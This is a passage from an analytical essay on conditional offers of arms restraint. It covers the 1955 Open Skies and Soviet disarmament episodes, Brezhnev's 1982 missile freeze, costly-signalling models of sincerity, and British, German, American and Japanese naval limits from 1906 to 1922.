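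Later that month, at a summit in Geneva, Eisenhower made a new proposal, known as Open Skies, under which the two countries would exchange military blueprints and let each other's aircraft photograph their territory. The U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 256th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1955) records Eisenhower's account that Khrushchev told him at the buffet afterwards that the idea was impractical and mainly propaganda. CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023), a set of case studies of nuclear cooperation between great powers, counts Open Skies as a failure.

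Open Skies had other uses, however. Henry Cabot Lodge, the American representative at the United Nations, thought Britain and France had been too ready to take Soviet schemes at face value. Lodge (1955), in *Letter From the Representative at the United Nations (Lodge)*, told Stassen that Open Skies had ended this problem "at one stroke" and won the United States "unprecedented advantage". He wanted to keep attention on the proposal so that the allies could not "wriggle away".

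On 25 August Stassen told the Soviet chargé d'affaires that the United States would treat its earlier positions as "reserved and inactive", neither withdrawing nor reaffirming them, according to the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of a Conversation, Department of State, Washington, August 25, 1955* (1955). On 6 September the United States formally applied this reservation to all its pre-Geneva disarmament proposals. In 1956 it rejected the ceiling of 1 to 1.5 million troops and asked for 2.5 million. Stassen said the old figure had been part of a set of conditions that Moscow did not accept.

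At the end of 1955 Stassen told Dulles over dinner that his group had concluded substantial disarmament would not be in the American interest. Dulles replied, according to his own *Memorandum of a Conversation* (1955), that they could not go on much longer "pretending that we were for reduction of armament".

Evangelista (1990), in *Cooperation Theory and Disarmament Negotiations in the 1950s*, concluded from declassified American documents that the United States and the Soviet Union were close to agreement on the main terms by May 1955, but that the United States did not want an agreement. The game was therefore Deadlock, in which at least one side prefers mutual arming to mutual disarmament, and not a prisoner's dilemma. He used the case to criticize both tit-for-tat and Osgood's GRIT. Tit-for-tat treats each government as a single actor and so overlooks domestic pressures to keep arming.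 GRIT assumes that the main obstacle is leaders' mistrust, but a Soviet concession could not remove an American preference for keeping the weapons.

The Soviet acceptance did not cause the American change of mind, though. In January a general at the Defense Department had already argued that the United States should stop saying it wished to eliminate nuclear weapons, because no inspector could account for all the material governments had already produced. The Soviet Union admitted much the same in its own plan, so the technical objection was real. But in March the Western powers had put forward a plan that included eventual abolition, so the United States was publicly offering something that much of its government no longer wanted.

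Moscow may not have wanted a treaty either. Its plan, which came days after West Germany joined NATO, demanded the closure of foreign bases. In another exchange in Hansard, Harold Macmillan, Eden's foreign secretary, told Parliament in November that the Soviet government had "never accepted control". Warbey objected that Moscow had gone a long way towards the Western proposals on inspection. The evidence of American reluctance is strong because private American records are available, and it would be unfair to read the Soviet plan as more sincere just because fewer private Soviet records are available.

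### Brezhnev's missile freeze of 1982

In the late 1970s the Soviet Union began deploying the SS-20, a mobile missile with three nuclear warheads that could reach any capital in Western Europe. NATO decided in December 1979 to install 572 American cruise and Pershing II missiles from late 1983, while seeking talks that might make them unnecessary. The Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev responded by offering to stop at 120 SS-20s if NATO turned down the American missiles, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. He later suggested, in *Letter From Soviet General Secretary Brezhnev to President Reagan*, that both sides freeze medium-range missiles in Europe at their existing level.

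On 16 March 1982 Brezhnev announced a freeze of his own. The Soviet Union would deploy no more SS-20s in its European territory as long as the United States made no "practical preparations" to install its missiles. By the American count, the Soviet Union then had 300 SS-20s with 900 warheads. NATO had not deployed any of its 572 planned missiles.

Ronald Reagan's White House replied the same day that the "unilateral moratorium" was "neither unilateral, nor a moratorium", in a statement kept by the Reagan Library (1982). The moratorium was conditional on NATO's plans, and it left the Soviet Union free to add missiles east of the Ural mountains, many of which could still hit Western Europe because an SS-20 had a range of about 4,800 kilometres. The White House also said the Soviet Union had already prepared new sites on both sides of the Urals. It called the offer an attempt to divide NATO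 and pointed to its own proposal, the "zero option", under which NATO would cancel its deployment if the Soviet Union destroyed its missiles. Edwin Meese, Reagan's counsellor, compared Brezhnev to a football team that is winning 50 to nothing and wants to freeze the score, according to NZPA-Reuter's *West sees Soviet missile freeze as propaganda ploy*.

The freeze may not have required a change of plan. Earlier that month a Soviet spokesman had said that no SS-20s had gone to European soil since Brezhnev's visit to Bonn in November, according to Papers Past's *SS20 spread ‘halted’*. If he was right, Brezhnev was announcing a halt that was already months old. But Caspar Weinberger, the American Secretary of Defense, said that a new SS-20 was appearing every five days. *The Hard Truths of the Brezhnev Legacy*, published by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative advocacy group, asserts that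 deployment continued after the freeze. By 1985 the Soviet Union had more than 400 SS-20s in service, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Russian Easter Overture*. That total does not prove a breach, because the pledge had never covered Soviet Asia and its condition lapsed when NATO went ahead.

West European governments did not change their policy. A British official said there was "very little in it", and the West German government said the step's value depended on whether Moscow really wanted a turning point. Public opinion was less settled. Time's *Playing Nuclear Poker* judged that the offers by Brezhnev and his successor, Yuri Andropov, had increased opposition to the American missiles and made it more likely that governments would delay or block them.

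But the opposition was already large. Before the freeze, a demonstration in Amsterdam had drawn 350,000 people. One of its organisers, Wim Bartels, told Time's *Diplomacy* around the time of the Bonn visit that he would go on campaigning against both sides' missiles, so he at least was not following Moscow's lead. In his speech, Brezhnev also threatened to put the United States in "an analogous position" if the missiles were deployed. According to Time's *Thinking About The Unthinkable*, such scare talk from either capital was energising the American movement for a nuclear freeze. The NATO deployment began on schedule in late 1983, so if the offer was meant to stop it by influencing European voters, it failed.

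### Signs that an offer is not meant for acceptance

These cases suggest several signs that an offer is aimed at other audiences. One is that the offer comes when its maker has finished its own programme, as the Soviet Union may have done with its European SS-20s. Another is that the offer freezes a lead. NATO objected on this ground to Russia's 2019 offer not to be first to deploy medium-range missiles, saying that Russia had already deployed some. A third is that the offer includes no inspection, as with the Soviet call in 1948 for cuts of one-third. The clearest sign is that the maker withdraws the offer, or puts it aside, when the rival accepts.

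None of these proves bad faith. A government that has just completed a programme loses least by stopping, and may sincerely wish to stop. A government that is ahead will rarely offer to fall behind. A secretive government may refuse inspection because it fears spies, a fear the Soviet Union expressed in 1949 when it rejected a French plan for a verified count of arms. But when a government with a finished programme and a large lead offers restraint without inspection, its rival would have to give up a great deal for very little, whatever the offer's maker intended.

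The Western plan of 1955 would have passed the tests of timing, lead and inspection. It demanded deep cuts and extensive controls, and the United States was still expanding its nuclear arsenal. The problem became clear only when the Soviet Union accepted the plan. A more useful test beforehand is to ask, as Nogee did of the Baruch Plan, whether the plan needs the term that the rival cannot accept. If it does not, the rival can offer to accept everything else and see whether the side that proposed the plan will drop that term.

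### When an offer made for show has real effects

An insincere offer can still bind its maker. In the Deadlock example, a government whose offer has been accepted loses one point by keeping its word, so it will keep it if the embarrassment of backing out would be worse than losing a point. In 1955 the embarrassment was too small to hold the United States to its position, but there was some. Lodge later wrote to Stassen that Stassen should have authority to lift the reservation on earlier American policies, particularly on conventional forces.

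Reagan's zero option fared better than Brezhnev's freeze, though in 1982 it looked at least as hard to accept. It asked Moscow to destroy hundreds of working missiles if NATO cancelled missiles it had not yet installed. By 1987 NATO had installed missiles it could trade, and Reagan and Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which eliminated both sides' missiles of this type.

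An offer can also affect a rival through the rival's own politics. Members of Congress who wanted to stop American nuclear tests could point to Gorbachev's test halt, even while the Reagan administration dismissed it. Lodge expected something similar from Open Skies. He doubted that Stassen would get a Soviet agreement in talks, but thought "the pressure of world opinion" would produce one. He was wrong, but his letter shows that an offer meant to impress third parties can also be meant to win agreement.

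Motives are usually mixed. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) argues that states often use arms-control talks to seek a competitive advantage, and warns against treating the talks as purely cooperative. A government may want lower costs, a better image and a weaker rival, and its departments may disagree about which matters most. In 1982 an analyst at the International Institute for Strategic Studies saw Brezhnev's freeze as propaganda but also as a possible attempt to speed up the missile talks, because the Soviet leaders were "desperately concerned that things may come apart". *Nuclear weapons move* (1982), an editorial in the New Zealand newspaper *The Press*, found it just as hard to tell whether Reagan's reply was meant for Moscow, the allies or American voters. It also noted that Brezhnev had good economic reasons to avoid another arms race.

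Nuclear testing shows how propaganda can turn into negotiation. The Soviet Union had called for an end to tests since May 1955 but had not proposed a system of supervision, which the West required before it would consider a ban. On 14 June 1957 the Soviet Union accepted an international commission with control posts on its territory. Nogee judged that this put the United States on the defensive and won the Soviet Union a propaganda victory, particularly in Asia, where people feared fallout. The concession also removed the West's main reason for refusing to talk. In the summer of 1958 experts from East and West met to work out how to detect secret tests, and that October the three nuclear powers began negotiating a ban.

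## The view that only costly and checkable offers work

The West agreed to test-ban talks only after Moscow had accepted control posts, which fits the third view of conditional offers. A government that plans to cheat has a strong reason to keep inspectors out, so a rival that doubts an offer can ask what a liar would lose by making it.

### What a cheat would refuse to pay

Suppose a government offers restraint and its rival cannot tell whether it is sincere. A sincere government wants mutual restraint, which is worth 4 to it. An insincere one wants to build in secret while the rival holds back, which is worth 5 to it. A race is worth 2 to either. If the rival believes the offer, a sincere government gains 2 compared with a race, and an insincere one gains 3.

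A government might back its offer with an act that costs every government the same, such as a worldwide publicity campaign. A sincere government will pay up to 2 to make its rival believe the offer, but an insincere one will pay up to 3. If the campaign costs 1, both will run it, so the rival learns nothing. A more expensive campaign does not help either, because at a cost of 2.5, for example, only the insincere government would pay.

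An act can distinguish a sincere government from an insincere one only if the sincere government would lose at most 2 by taking it and the insincere one would lose more than 3. The figures in this table are illustrative.

| Act | Cost to a sincere government | Cost to an insincere one | Who would do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publicity campaign | 1 | 1 | Both |
| Scrapping warships | 1.5 | 3.5 | Only the sincere |
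| Admitting inspectors | 0.5 | 3.5 | Only the sincere |

A government that scraps warships, as the United States offered to do in 1921, loses 1.5 in protection whether or not it is sincere. An insincere government loses another 2 because it also wanted the ships for an attack. Either type loses 0.5 in military secrets by admitting inspectors. But if the inspectors would catch a cheat at once, the cheat would lose a further 3, because its rival would go back to racing and leave it with 2 instead of 5.

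The political scientist Andrew Kydd (2000) stated more generally, in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, that trustworthy players can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation.

Whether a government can make a costly and checkable offer of restraint depends partly on geography and technology. Jervis argued that the security dilemma eases when defensive forces differ from offensive ones, because a government can then give up the forces it would need to attack and still protect itself. When the same weapon serves both purposes, as Britain's navy did, an honest government may lose more by giving it up than it stands to gain.

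The political scientist Charles Glaser and other scholars treat restraint itself as a signal. Yoder and Haynes (2020) report in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* that these scholars point to cuts in military investment, spending on mainly defensive technology, and passing up easy chances to expand. These choices hurt an expansionist state more than one that only wants to be safe. Glaser and others also argue that a state very unsure of a rival's intentions may run less risk by trying to cooperate than by competing, because competition ensures hostility even if the rival meant no harm.

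Schelling saw that openness has the same property. In his 1960 essay *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization*, he wrote that a side that reveals its weapons gives up the possibility of "surreptitiously achieving a dominant superiority". He called such losses the price of arms control. He also thought openness could be worth having for its own sake. If each side feels safe as long as the other has no more than twice as many missiles, both can stop at a modest level when they know each other's numbers, but they may feel they have to keep building if they are guessing.

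But a sincere government may also refuse inspection. Schelling noted that methods of getting reliable information about missiles might also show an attacker where to aim. In the table, this would raise a sincere government's cost of admitting inspectors, perhaps above 2, and its refusal would then be weak evidence of its intentions. It therefore matters a good deal whether inspectors can count weapons without learning much else.

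### Costs paid now and costs paid later

Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two kinds of costly signal. A leader sinks costs by incurring them at the start, for example by mobilising troops. A leader ties hands by acting so that failing to follow through later would bring punishment, usually from voters. In the equilibria of Fearon's models, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal.

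Spending money up front, a sunk cost, does more to make a threat credible than to make an offer of restraint credible. A government that cares more about a disputed province will usually spend more to convince its rival that it would fight, so heavy spending can distinguish it from a government that cares less. But when the offer is one of restraint, a government that plans to cheat has the most to gain from being believed. Its spending is therefore poor evidence of sincerity unless it also reduces the government's ability to cheat, as scrapping warships does.

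Tied hands work differently. Suppose voters would punish a government that broke a public pledge, reducing its payoff by 2, and that mutual restraint is worth 4 to any government, sincere or not. An insincere government would get 5 − 2 = 3 by breaking the pledge and 4 by keeping it, so it would keep the pledge. The rival can therefore expect restraint without knowing which type of government it faces. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, credits Fearon with clarifying this difference between committing oneself and signalling one's intentions, which earlier writers had often confused.

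However, voters can punish only breaches they discover. If they had a one-in-four chance of discovering the breach, the expected penalty would be 0.5, and an insincere government would get 4.5 by cheating. With these numbers, the pledge holds only if the chance of discovery is at least one in two. A government that controls its press and does not face elections will find it hard to commit itself in this way, and may have to rely on inspectors.

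Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2021) added instalment costs and reducible costs to Fearon's two categories. Permanent inspection looks like an instalment cost, since the host bears the burden every year. For offers of restraint, this has an advantage over a single sacrifice because the rival can see each year whether the offerer is still willing to bear it.

Words alone can sometimes be enough to prevent an arms race, which counts against the strictest form of this view. *Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) models an assurance game between two players who almost certainly both prefer that neither should arm. A small chance that the other player will always arm can still start a race, because the players' fear of each other can lead both to arm. But if that chance is small enough, talking beforehand can make a race very unlikely.

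Other people may also bear the costs that make a leader's words believable. According to *Costly Adjustments, Markets and International Reassurance*, leaders can reveal that they intend to cooperate simply by saying so, provided that competing firms make expensive changes because they expect cooperation. One could imagine shipyards switching to merchant vessels after a government announced a halt in naval building. The rival would then have the shipyards' behavior as evidence, in addition to the announcement. This works only if the firms have good reason to believe their own leaders.

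### How much one act can change a rival's mind

Real acts seldom separate sincere governments from insincere ones perfectly. Some cheats will scrap warships anyway, perhaps because the ships are old. Suppose a rival starts with a 40 per cent belief that the offerer is sincere. It thinks that every sincere government would scrap the ships and that one insincere government in ten would too. After the scrapping, Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives a new belief of

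(0.4 × 1) / (0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.1) = 0.4 / 0.46 ≈ 0.87.

That is well above the two-thirds a player needed in the assurance game. If every insincere government would also have scrapped the ships, the rival's belief that the government was sincere would have stayed at 40 per cent. If one in three would have done so, it would have risen to exactly two-thirds. So to persuade this rival, a sincere government only has to be three times as likely as an insincere one to take the action.

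A more suspicious rival needs more evidence. If it starts at 10 per cent, the same scrapping raises its belief to about 53 per cent, and it should still race. A second, equally telling act would raise its belief to about 92 per cent. Officials in one government can start this far apart, so a concession may satisfy the foreign minister but not the defence minister, even if both are reasoning soundly.

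### Dividing a large concession

A sincere government may be too afraid of exploitation to make the one big sacrifice that would prove its intentions. In *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005), Kydd proposed beginning with a smaller one. He modelled a two-round contest in which neither player knows whether the other is sincere. In each round, the players choose at the same time whether to hold back or race. Yoder and Haynes illustrate the model with these payoffs.

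| | Both hold back | It races alone | It holds back alone | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere player | 2 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Insincere player | 1 | 2 | −1 | 0 |

The first round is a smaller version of the second, with every payoff multiplied by some number s. Each player initially believes the other is sincere with probability t. Kydd looked for values of s at which only the sincere players hold back in the first round, so that they can recognise each other and cooperate in the second.

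An insincere player who holds back in the first round loses s, whatever the other player does. In return it can hope to exploit a trusting opponent in the second round, which is worth 2 and has a chance t of happening. It will not bother to pretend if

s > 2t.

A sincere player who holds back in the first round gains s if the other player is sincere too and loses s if not. It also gains the 2 from mutual restraint in the second round if the other player is sincere. It will therefore take the risk if

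ts − (1 − t)s + 2t > 0.

When t is below one half, this means s must be less than 2t/(1 − 2t). If one side thinks there is a one-in-three chance that the other is sincere, the first round must matter between two-thirds as much and twice as much as the second. If it thinks the chance is one in ten, the first round must matter between 20 and 25 per cent as much as the second.

Some suitable first step always exists, so Kydd believed that sincere states could come to cooperate "no matter how mistrustful they are to begin with". But the range of suitable steps becomes very narrow when trust is low. No government can measure the importance of a concession to within a few percentage points, and the two sides may value it differently.

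The lower limit also qualifies Osgood's advice to start small. If the first step is too small, a party planning to cheat will match it and wait for a chance to gain more by cheating later. Kydd's *Overcoming Mistrust* (2000) supports starting with small gestures and extends the idea to groups of more than two. The gestures must still be large enough that a party planning to cheat would rather not make them.

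Yoder and Haynes tested the two-round model on 321 people, nearly all of them undergraduates, at Purdue University. The computer paired players at random and showed each player whether they had the payoffs of a sincere or an insincere player. Players knew only the odds that their partner was sincere (one in three, one in two or two in three). The first-round stakes ranged from one-fifth of the second-round stakes to double the second-round stakes. Between rounds, players guessed whether their partner was sincere and said how sure they were.

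The mechanism worked in the direction Kydd predicted. Sincere pairs cooperated most often in the second round when the first-round stakes were intermediate. Among players who held back, the share who were sincere was under 60 per cent at the lowest stakes and nearly 85 per cent at the highest. Holding back also increased a partner's confidence more when the stakes were higher.

But the players cooperated much less than the theory implied. The experimenters had chosen conditions that favoured cooperation, and the model predicted that sincere pairs would always cooperate in the second round in 14 of the 18 combinations of trust and stakes. When initial trust was low, sincere pairs failed to cooperate 60 to 80 per cent of the time, even at intermediate stakes. The players were students who knew the payoffs in advance and played for a couple of dollars a round at most. Governments have more time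 to think and better advice, but they have far more to lose and do not know each other's payoffs.

Kydd's main historical case is more encouraging. He argued that Gorbachev persuaded even very suspicious Western observers by taking a series of dramatic steps, often unilateral, that an expansionist leader would not have taken. Some of the steps that impressed the West were domestic. Between 1985 and 1987, Gorbachev released dissidents from internal exile and made it easier for persecuted Soviet Jews to emigrate. The United States could do little to exploit these acts, so large gestures of this kind were less risky than a large cut in weapons would have been at the time. But they were only indirect evidence about missiles.

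### Restraint that the other side misreads

Schelling thought rivals could limit their arms without first trusting each other. He suspected that pretending to trust each other made it harder to see what they had in common, and he pointed out that ancient despots had kept the peace by exchanging hostages while still hating each other. He thought arms control might take the form of "a proposal embodied in unilateral action", which would continue only as long as the other side matched it.

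His example was the halt in nuclear testing then under way. Neither side had signed anything, but each would probably resume if the other did, and he thought this was the main thing holding any arms agreement together. The Soviet Union resumed testing about a year after the essay appeared. The threat of American resumption had not deterred it, and the United States had no inspectors who could have warned it in advance.

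Without a written agreement, each side has to work out from the other's behaviour what the other is proposing. Schelling therefore wanted simple limits that both sides would recognise. A halt to all nuclear tests would last longer than a selective one, because two governments choosing separately which yields and altitudes to give up would be unlikely to choose the same ones or to agree that their choices were equivalent.

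Downs and Rocke (1990) studied this process, which they call tacit bargaining, in *Tacit Bargaining, Arms Races, and Arms Control*. A state bargains tacitly when it uses actions rather than words to bring about a result that needs some voluntary cooperation from the other side. An earlier article, *Tacit Bargaining and Arms Control*, quotes an unusually bold version that the physicist Richard Garwin suggested in 1985. The United States would send half its missile submarines to the Antarctic, pile 20 metres of earth over half its Minuteman silos and mothball half its bombers. If the Soviet Union did the same within six weeks, the cuts would become permanent.

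Garwin's plan would have been easy to see and understand, but it would have been weaker evidence of good intentions. The United States could have dug out its silos and recalled its submarines, so cheating would have risked only six weeks of reduced strength.

Most gestures are smaller than this and easier to miss. The article simulated arms races in which a state might reciprocate, ignore the other side, or reciprocate cautiously by answering a concession with a smaller one. Suppose that countries A and B each build 10 missiles a year, and A cuts back to 6. If B cautiously matches half the cut, it builds 8. But if B wrongly believes that A built 9, it builds 9.5. If A also overcounts by three, it thinks that B built 12.5 and responded to restraint by speeding up. Each country then has apparent proof that the other did not want to slow down, although both did.

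The simulation included a bias in how the states judged each other. According to the article, a larger bias would have made tacit bargaining almost impossible, and a smaller one would have been "historically naive". Besides miscounting, Downs, Rocke and Siverson, in *Arms Races and Cooperation*, also consider errors caused by deception, misinterpretation and governments that do not fully control their own forces.

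Whether the two sides know about each other's errors may matter a great deal. *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2025) finds that public misperceptions eventually lead to cooperation, whereas private ones lead to conflict. In the missile example, A does not know that B counted 9, so it cannot understand why B cut so little. If the two countries shared their counts, A could see the mistake and correct it, or at least wait. This is a reason to have inspectors report to both governments.

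### Weakness, suspicion and changes of government

A rival may take a costly concession as a sign that the offerer lacks the resources to keep racing. The rival would then learn nothing about the offerer's intentions, and might decide to build faster and wait for the next concession. Schelling acknowledged that a side loses some bargaining power when it shows that its weapons are less impressive than others had supposed.

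The best protection is to give up the means of attack while keeping the means of retaliation. Schelling favoured forces that could survive a surprise attack and punish the attacker but were of little use for starting a war. He added that such arms control might cost more than the forces it replaced. A government that scraps its most threatening weapons and spends the savings, or more, on protecting the rest does not look short of money.

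Suspicion is harder to overcome, because a rival can nearly always find another explanation. If it decides that nine in ten insincere governments would also have scrapped the old warships, its estimate of the chance that the offerer is sincere rises only from 40 to 43 per cent. Soviet leaders went further and concluded that Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons was false. Offensive realists, who hold that states must assume the worst about each other, argue that this is normal. In their view, even honest states will not risk a costly signal when they feel insecure, and even hostile states will send one when they feel safe.

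Yoder and Haynes reply that this does not follow for rational states, since some intermediate level of risk should always separate the two types, but they accept that it may describe how people behave. An offerer can at least make suspicion harder to sustain by varying its concessions, as Osgood recommended. A rival that attributes scrapped ships to a lack of money can explain ten more the same way, but it needs another explanation when the offerer lets in inspectors. Schelling also had doubts about the offerer's side, thinking it too much to expect the American defence bureaucracy and a divided Congress to keep to one coherent policy and convey it accurately to a suspicious enemy.

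Even a completely convincing signal is evidence only about the government that sends it. Suppose the rival has become 87 per cent sure of the present leader, but sees a one-in-four chance that a successor will abandon the policy before the restraint has achieved its purpose. The chance that restraint will last is then 0.87 × 0.75, or about 65 per cent. That is just below two-thirds, so the rival should race even though it believes the leader.

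Public pledges that tie a leader's hands help least when the government changes, since voters who elect an opponent of the policy are unlikely to punish the opponent for dropping it. Physical sacrifices last longer, because a new government can repudiate a pledge on its first day but may need years to replace scrapped warships, and inspectors in the shipyards would see the work begin. That delay would also hurt the country making the offer if its rival cheated, so it can safely make such a sacrifice only if the rival also gives up something slow to replace.

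## Naval building limits, 1906 to 1938: when rivals accepted

Few weapons were better suited to an offer of restraint than the battleship of the early twentieth century. It took about two years to build and was hard to hide, so a government that scrapped one could not quickly replace it, and rivals could usually count the ones it had left. Germany still turned down British offers in 1907, 1912 and 1913, but Britain and Japan accepted an American one in 1921.

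### Campbell-Bannerman's smaller programme

In February 1906 Britain launched HMS *Dreadnought*, whose speed and heavy guns made older battleships obsolete. That July the new Liberal government of Sir Henry Campbell-Bannerman cut the building programme it had inherited from four ships of the new type to three, from five ocean-going destroyers to two, and from twelve submarines to eight. Edmund Robertson, who spoke for the Admiralty in the House of Commons, put the eventual saving at about £2.5 million, according to Hansard's *Navy Estimates, 1906-7*. For the following year the government would provide for two large ships instead of four, and would add a third only if its proposals for reducing armaments failed at the coming peace conference at The Hague.

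Britain made the first move and attached a condition, but by its own account it was giving up ships it could do without. Robertson assured MPs that the navy's strength was "overwhelming" and that foreign navies had made less progress than the Admiralty had expected. Arthur Lee, replying for the Conservatives, said that people abroad already suspected Britain of trying to restrict the growth of its rivals. He added that the war minister had just promised to give a lead in disarmament while providing a larger force for service overseas.

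Campbell-Bannerman repeated the appeal in March 1907 in an article for *The Nation*, a Liberal weekly. He wrote that the world recognised British sea power as "non-aggressive" and that other naval powers would not see it as an obstacle to a truce. On 30 April the German chancellor, Bernhard von Bülow, told the Reichstag that Germany would take no part in any discussion of limits at The Hague. He said, according to The Spectator's *News of the Week* (1907), that his government had looked for a workable formula and found none. He also said that nobody could subject Germany to pressure, "even to moral pressure". The Spectator (1907) regretted the refusal but thought the Germans had a case, because Campbell-Bannerman was proposing that everyone spend less while the British navy stayed in control, in effect asking other countries to guarantee its position.

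Germany then built faster. Its 1906 navy law had provided for three large ships a year, and a 1908 amendment raised this to four a year for the next four years, according to Bönker (2015), in *Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912*. Steinberg (2009), in *The Novelle of 1908*, quotes the amendment as requiring the navy to replace its battleships and cruisers after 20 years, which brought forward their replacement dates.

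Britain was slow to follow through on its condition. A week after Bülow's speech, an MP asked whether the government would now start the third ship, and Campbell-Bannerman declined to say (Hansard, 1907). In late August a minister still called the question premature. The conference ended with a resolution that governments should study the matter further. Britain did build the ship, but for nearly four months after the refusal, Berlin had no confirmation that refusing would have any consequences.

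### Churchill's naval holidays

Winston Churchill, who took charge of the navy in October 1911, made the threat much clearer. He told Parliament on 18 March 1912 that Britain would build two capital ships (battleships or battle cruisers) for each one Germany added to its programme. If Germany dropped the three it planned for 1913, Britain would drop five. Neither side would need to negotiate or sign anything. Maurer (2014), a historian at the American Naval War College, traces two further versions of this "naval holiday". In March 1913 Churchill offered to cancel four ships if Germany cancelled or postponed two. He repeated the terms in Manchester that October and estimated they would save Britain £12 million and Germany £6 million over three years.

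Kaiser Wilhelm II replied courteously to the first offer that such a holiday was possible only between allies. Four days after Churchill's speech, Germany went ahead with another naval increase, according to Mental Floss' *World War I Centennial*. Rumours of the increase had reached London before Churchill spoke, so it was not a response to him. In February 1914 Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, the navy secretary and architect of the German fleet, said that he had read of the Manchester proposal only in the newspapers and that Germany would reject it even if Britain proposed it formally.

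Tirpitz aimed to give Germany two capital ships for every three British ones. By 1914, on Bönker's figures, Britain had 45 dreadnoughts in service or under construction and Germany had 26, or 58 per cent of the British number. A holiday that removed four British ships and two German ones would have left 41 and 24, or 59 per cent. Churchill was therefore right that a holiday would not have worsened Germany's relative position, but it would have held Germany well below the two-thirds it wanted.

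Germany also wanted a political understanding with Britain before it discussed ships. At home, Tirpitz feared that Churchill's appeals would strengthen the Social Democrats, who opposed naval increases and had become the largest party in the Reichstag in January 1912. A halt might also have put shipyard workers out of work. Some Germans saw the offer as a sign of weakness. A 1913 press report in the National Library of New Zealand quotes the conservative *Kreuz-Zeitung* as sure that Churchill had made it because England could not keep pace.

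Churchill was also addressing his own party, where many Liberals resented paying for battleships. In May 1914 he told his colleagues that he did not expect agreement but that, given the strong feeling about naval spending, he hoped they would let him put his case to Tirpitz. Bönker concludes that the talk of naval holidays after the failed negotiations of early 1912 was purely propaganda. Maurer believes Churchill was in earnest, and the German ambassador in London reported the same. Churchill's agenda for a meeting with Tirpitz also included limits on the size of ships and mutual inspections, which he would hardly have needed if he only wanted to impress Liberal voters. The foreign secretary and the prime minister stopped him from going.

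A better offer might have found supporters in Berlin. Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, who had succeeded Bülow as chancellor, wanted to curtail shipbuilding, and one treasury secretary resigned over the cost of the fleet. But the Kaiser consistently sided with Tirpitz. *Britannia Victorious* (Seligmann, 2024) reports that Captain Watson, the British naval attaché in Berlin, thought Tirpitz was losing influence after 1912 because Britain was clearly determined to stay ahead. If he was right, British shipbuilding was doing more than British offers to move Germany toward restraint, but the war began before his view could be tested.

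### Hughes names the ships

By 1921 the German fleet was gone, and the United States, Britain and Japan were planning new capital ships to compete with one another. President Warren Harding invited the main naval powers to Washington. His secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, kept the American plan secret until the conference opened on 12 November, according to Dickinson College's *Washington Naval Conference* (2020). Hughes then listed the ships each navy should give up. The table combines figures from Harding and Hughes (1921), in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament*, with The Spectator's summary (1921).

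| | New ships given up | Older ships scrapped | Tonnage given up | Capital ships kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 15 | 15 | 845,740 | 18 |
| Britain | 4 | 19 | 583,375 | 22 |
| Japan | 7 | 10 | 448,928 | 10 |

Japan would also abandon plans for eight ships that it had not begun. None of the three would start another capital ship for at least ten years. After that, each could replace old ships with new ones of up to 35,000 tons, within a total of 500,000 tons each for the United States and Britain and 300,000 for Japan, the 5:5:3 ratio.

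The United States offered the largest sacrifice, since it had spent more than $330 million on its new ships and some were over 80 per cent complete. Britain had not laid down its four new ships, and it had already scrapped some of the older ones on its list. Unlike Churchill, whose offer would have preserved Britain's existing lead, Hughes offered to give up a lead that the United States was about to gain.

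Hughes's offer was dramatic, but it was the most cautious form of conditional offer. He said that no naval power should have to make these sacrifices alone, and the United States would scrap nothing unless the others agreed. In terms of the costly-signal model, the list of ships to be scrapped would still have been dangerous for a government that secretly wanted naval supremacy, because it would have lost the means to achieve it as soon as its rivals accepted. Hughes had also put Henry Cabot Lodge, the senator who had led the fight against the Treaty of Versailles (and the grandfather of the later UN representative), on the American delegation, which made the Senate more likely to approve whatever Hughes signed.

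### The price of Japan's agreement

Japan wanted 70 per cent of the American tonnage, not 60, and it wanted to keep the battleship *Mutsu*. Hughes had listed the ship for scrapping as launched but unfinished, while Japanese newspapers insisted that it was already in commission. Japan kept the *Mutsu*, and in return the United States finished two more battleships and Britain built two new ones, as exceptions to the ten-year halt. Both countries scrapped older ships as these entered service. The final ceilings were 525,000 tons each for the United States and Britain, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy.

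Japan accepted 60 per cent in exchange for a limit on bases that was missing from Hughes's original plan. Article XIX of the treaty, printed in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), froze fortifications and naval bases on many Pacific islands, including the Philippines, Guam, Hong Kong, and Japanese islands from the Kuriles to Formosa (now Taiwan). It did not cover Hawaii or Singapore, so Britain could still build a base at Singapore. Without stronger bases in the western Pacific, the United States would find it much harder to use its larger fleet against Japan. The historian Sadao Asada judged that neither navy could now conduct offensive operations. In Jervis's terms, the bargain made both sides safer by weakening attack more than defence.

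The treaty had no inspectors. Each government had to tell the others when it laid down and completed a replacement ship, and what the ship displaced. Within six months of the treaty's entry into force, each navy had to strip the ships it was scrapping of their guns, ammunition and fire-control instruments, among other things. It then had another year to sink the ships, break them up or convert them into targets. These rules were enough because secretly building a battleship was much harder than secretly stockpiling weapons.

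### Why Britain and Japan said yes

Costlow (2022), in *Five Arms Control Lessons for the 100th Anniversary of the 1922 Washington Naval Conference*, argues that the treaty only ratified decisions the three governments had already made. In 1919 Britain had told its armed forces to budget on the assumption that there would be no great war for ten years. The American Congress wanted to balance the budget and satisfy the peace movement. Japan had increased its naval budget almost fivefold between 1917 and 1921 to build an "eight-eight" fleet of eight battleships and eight armoured cruisers. When Katō Tomosaburō, the navy minister who had designed that plan, learned of the American invitation, he said that Japan had no chance of completing it, "so I want to scrap it when given a chance".

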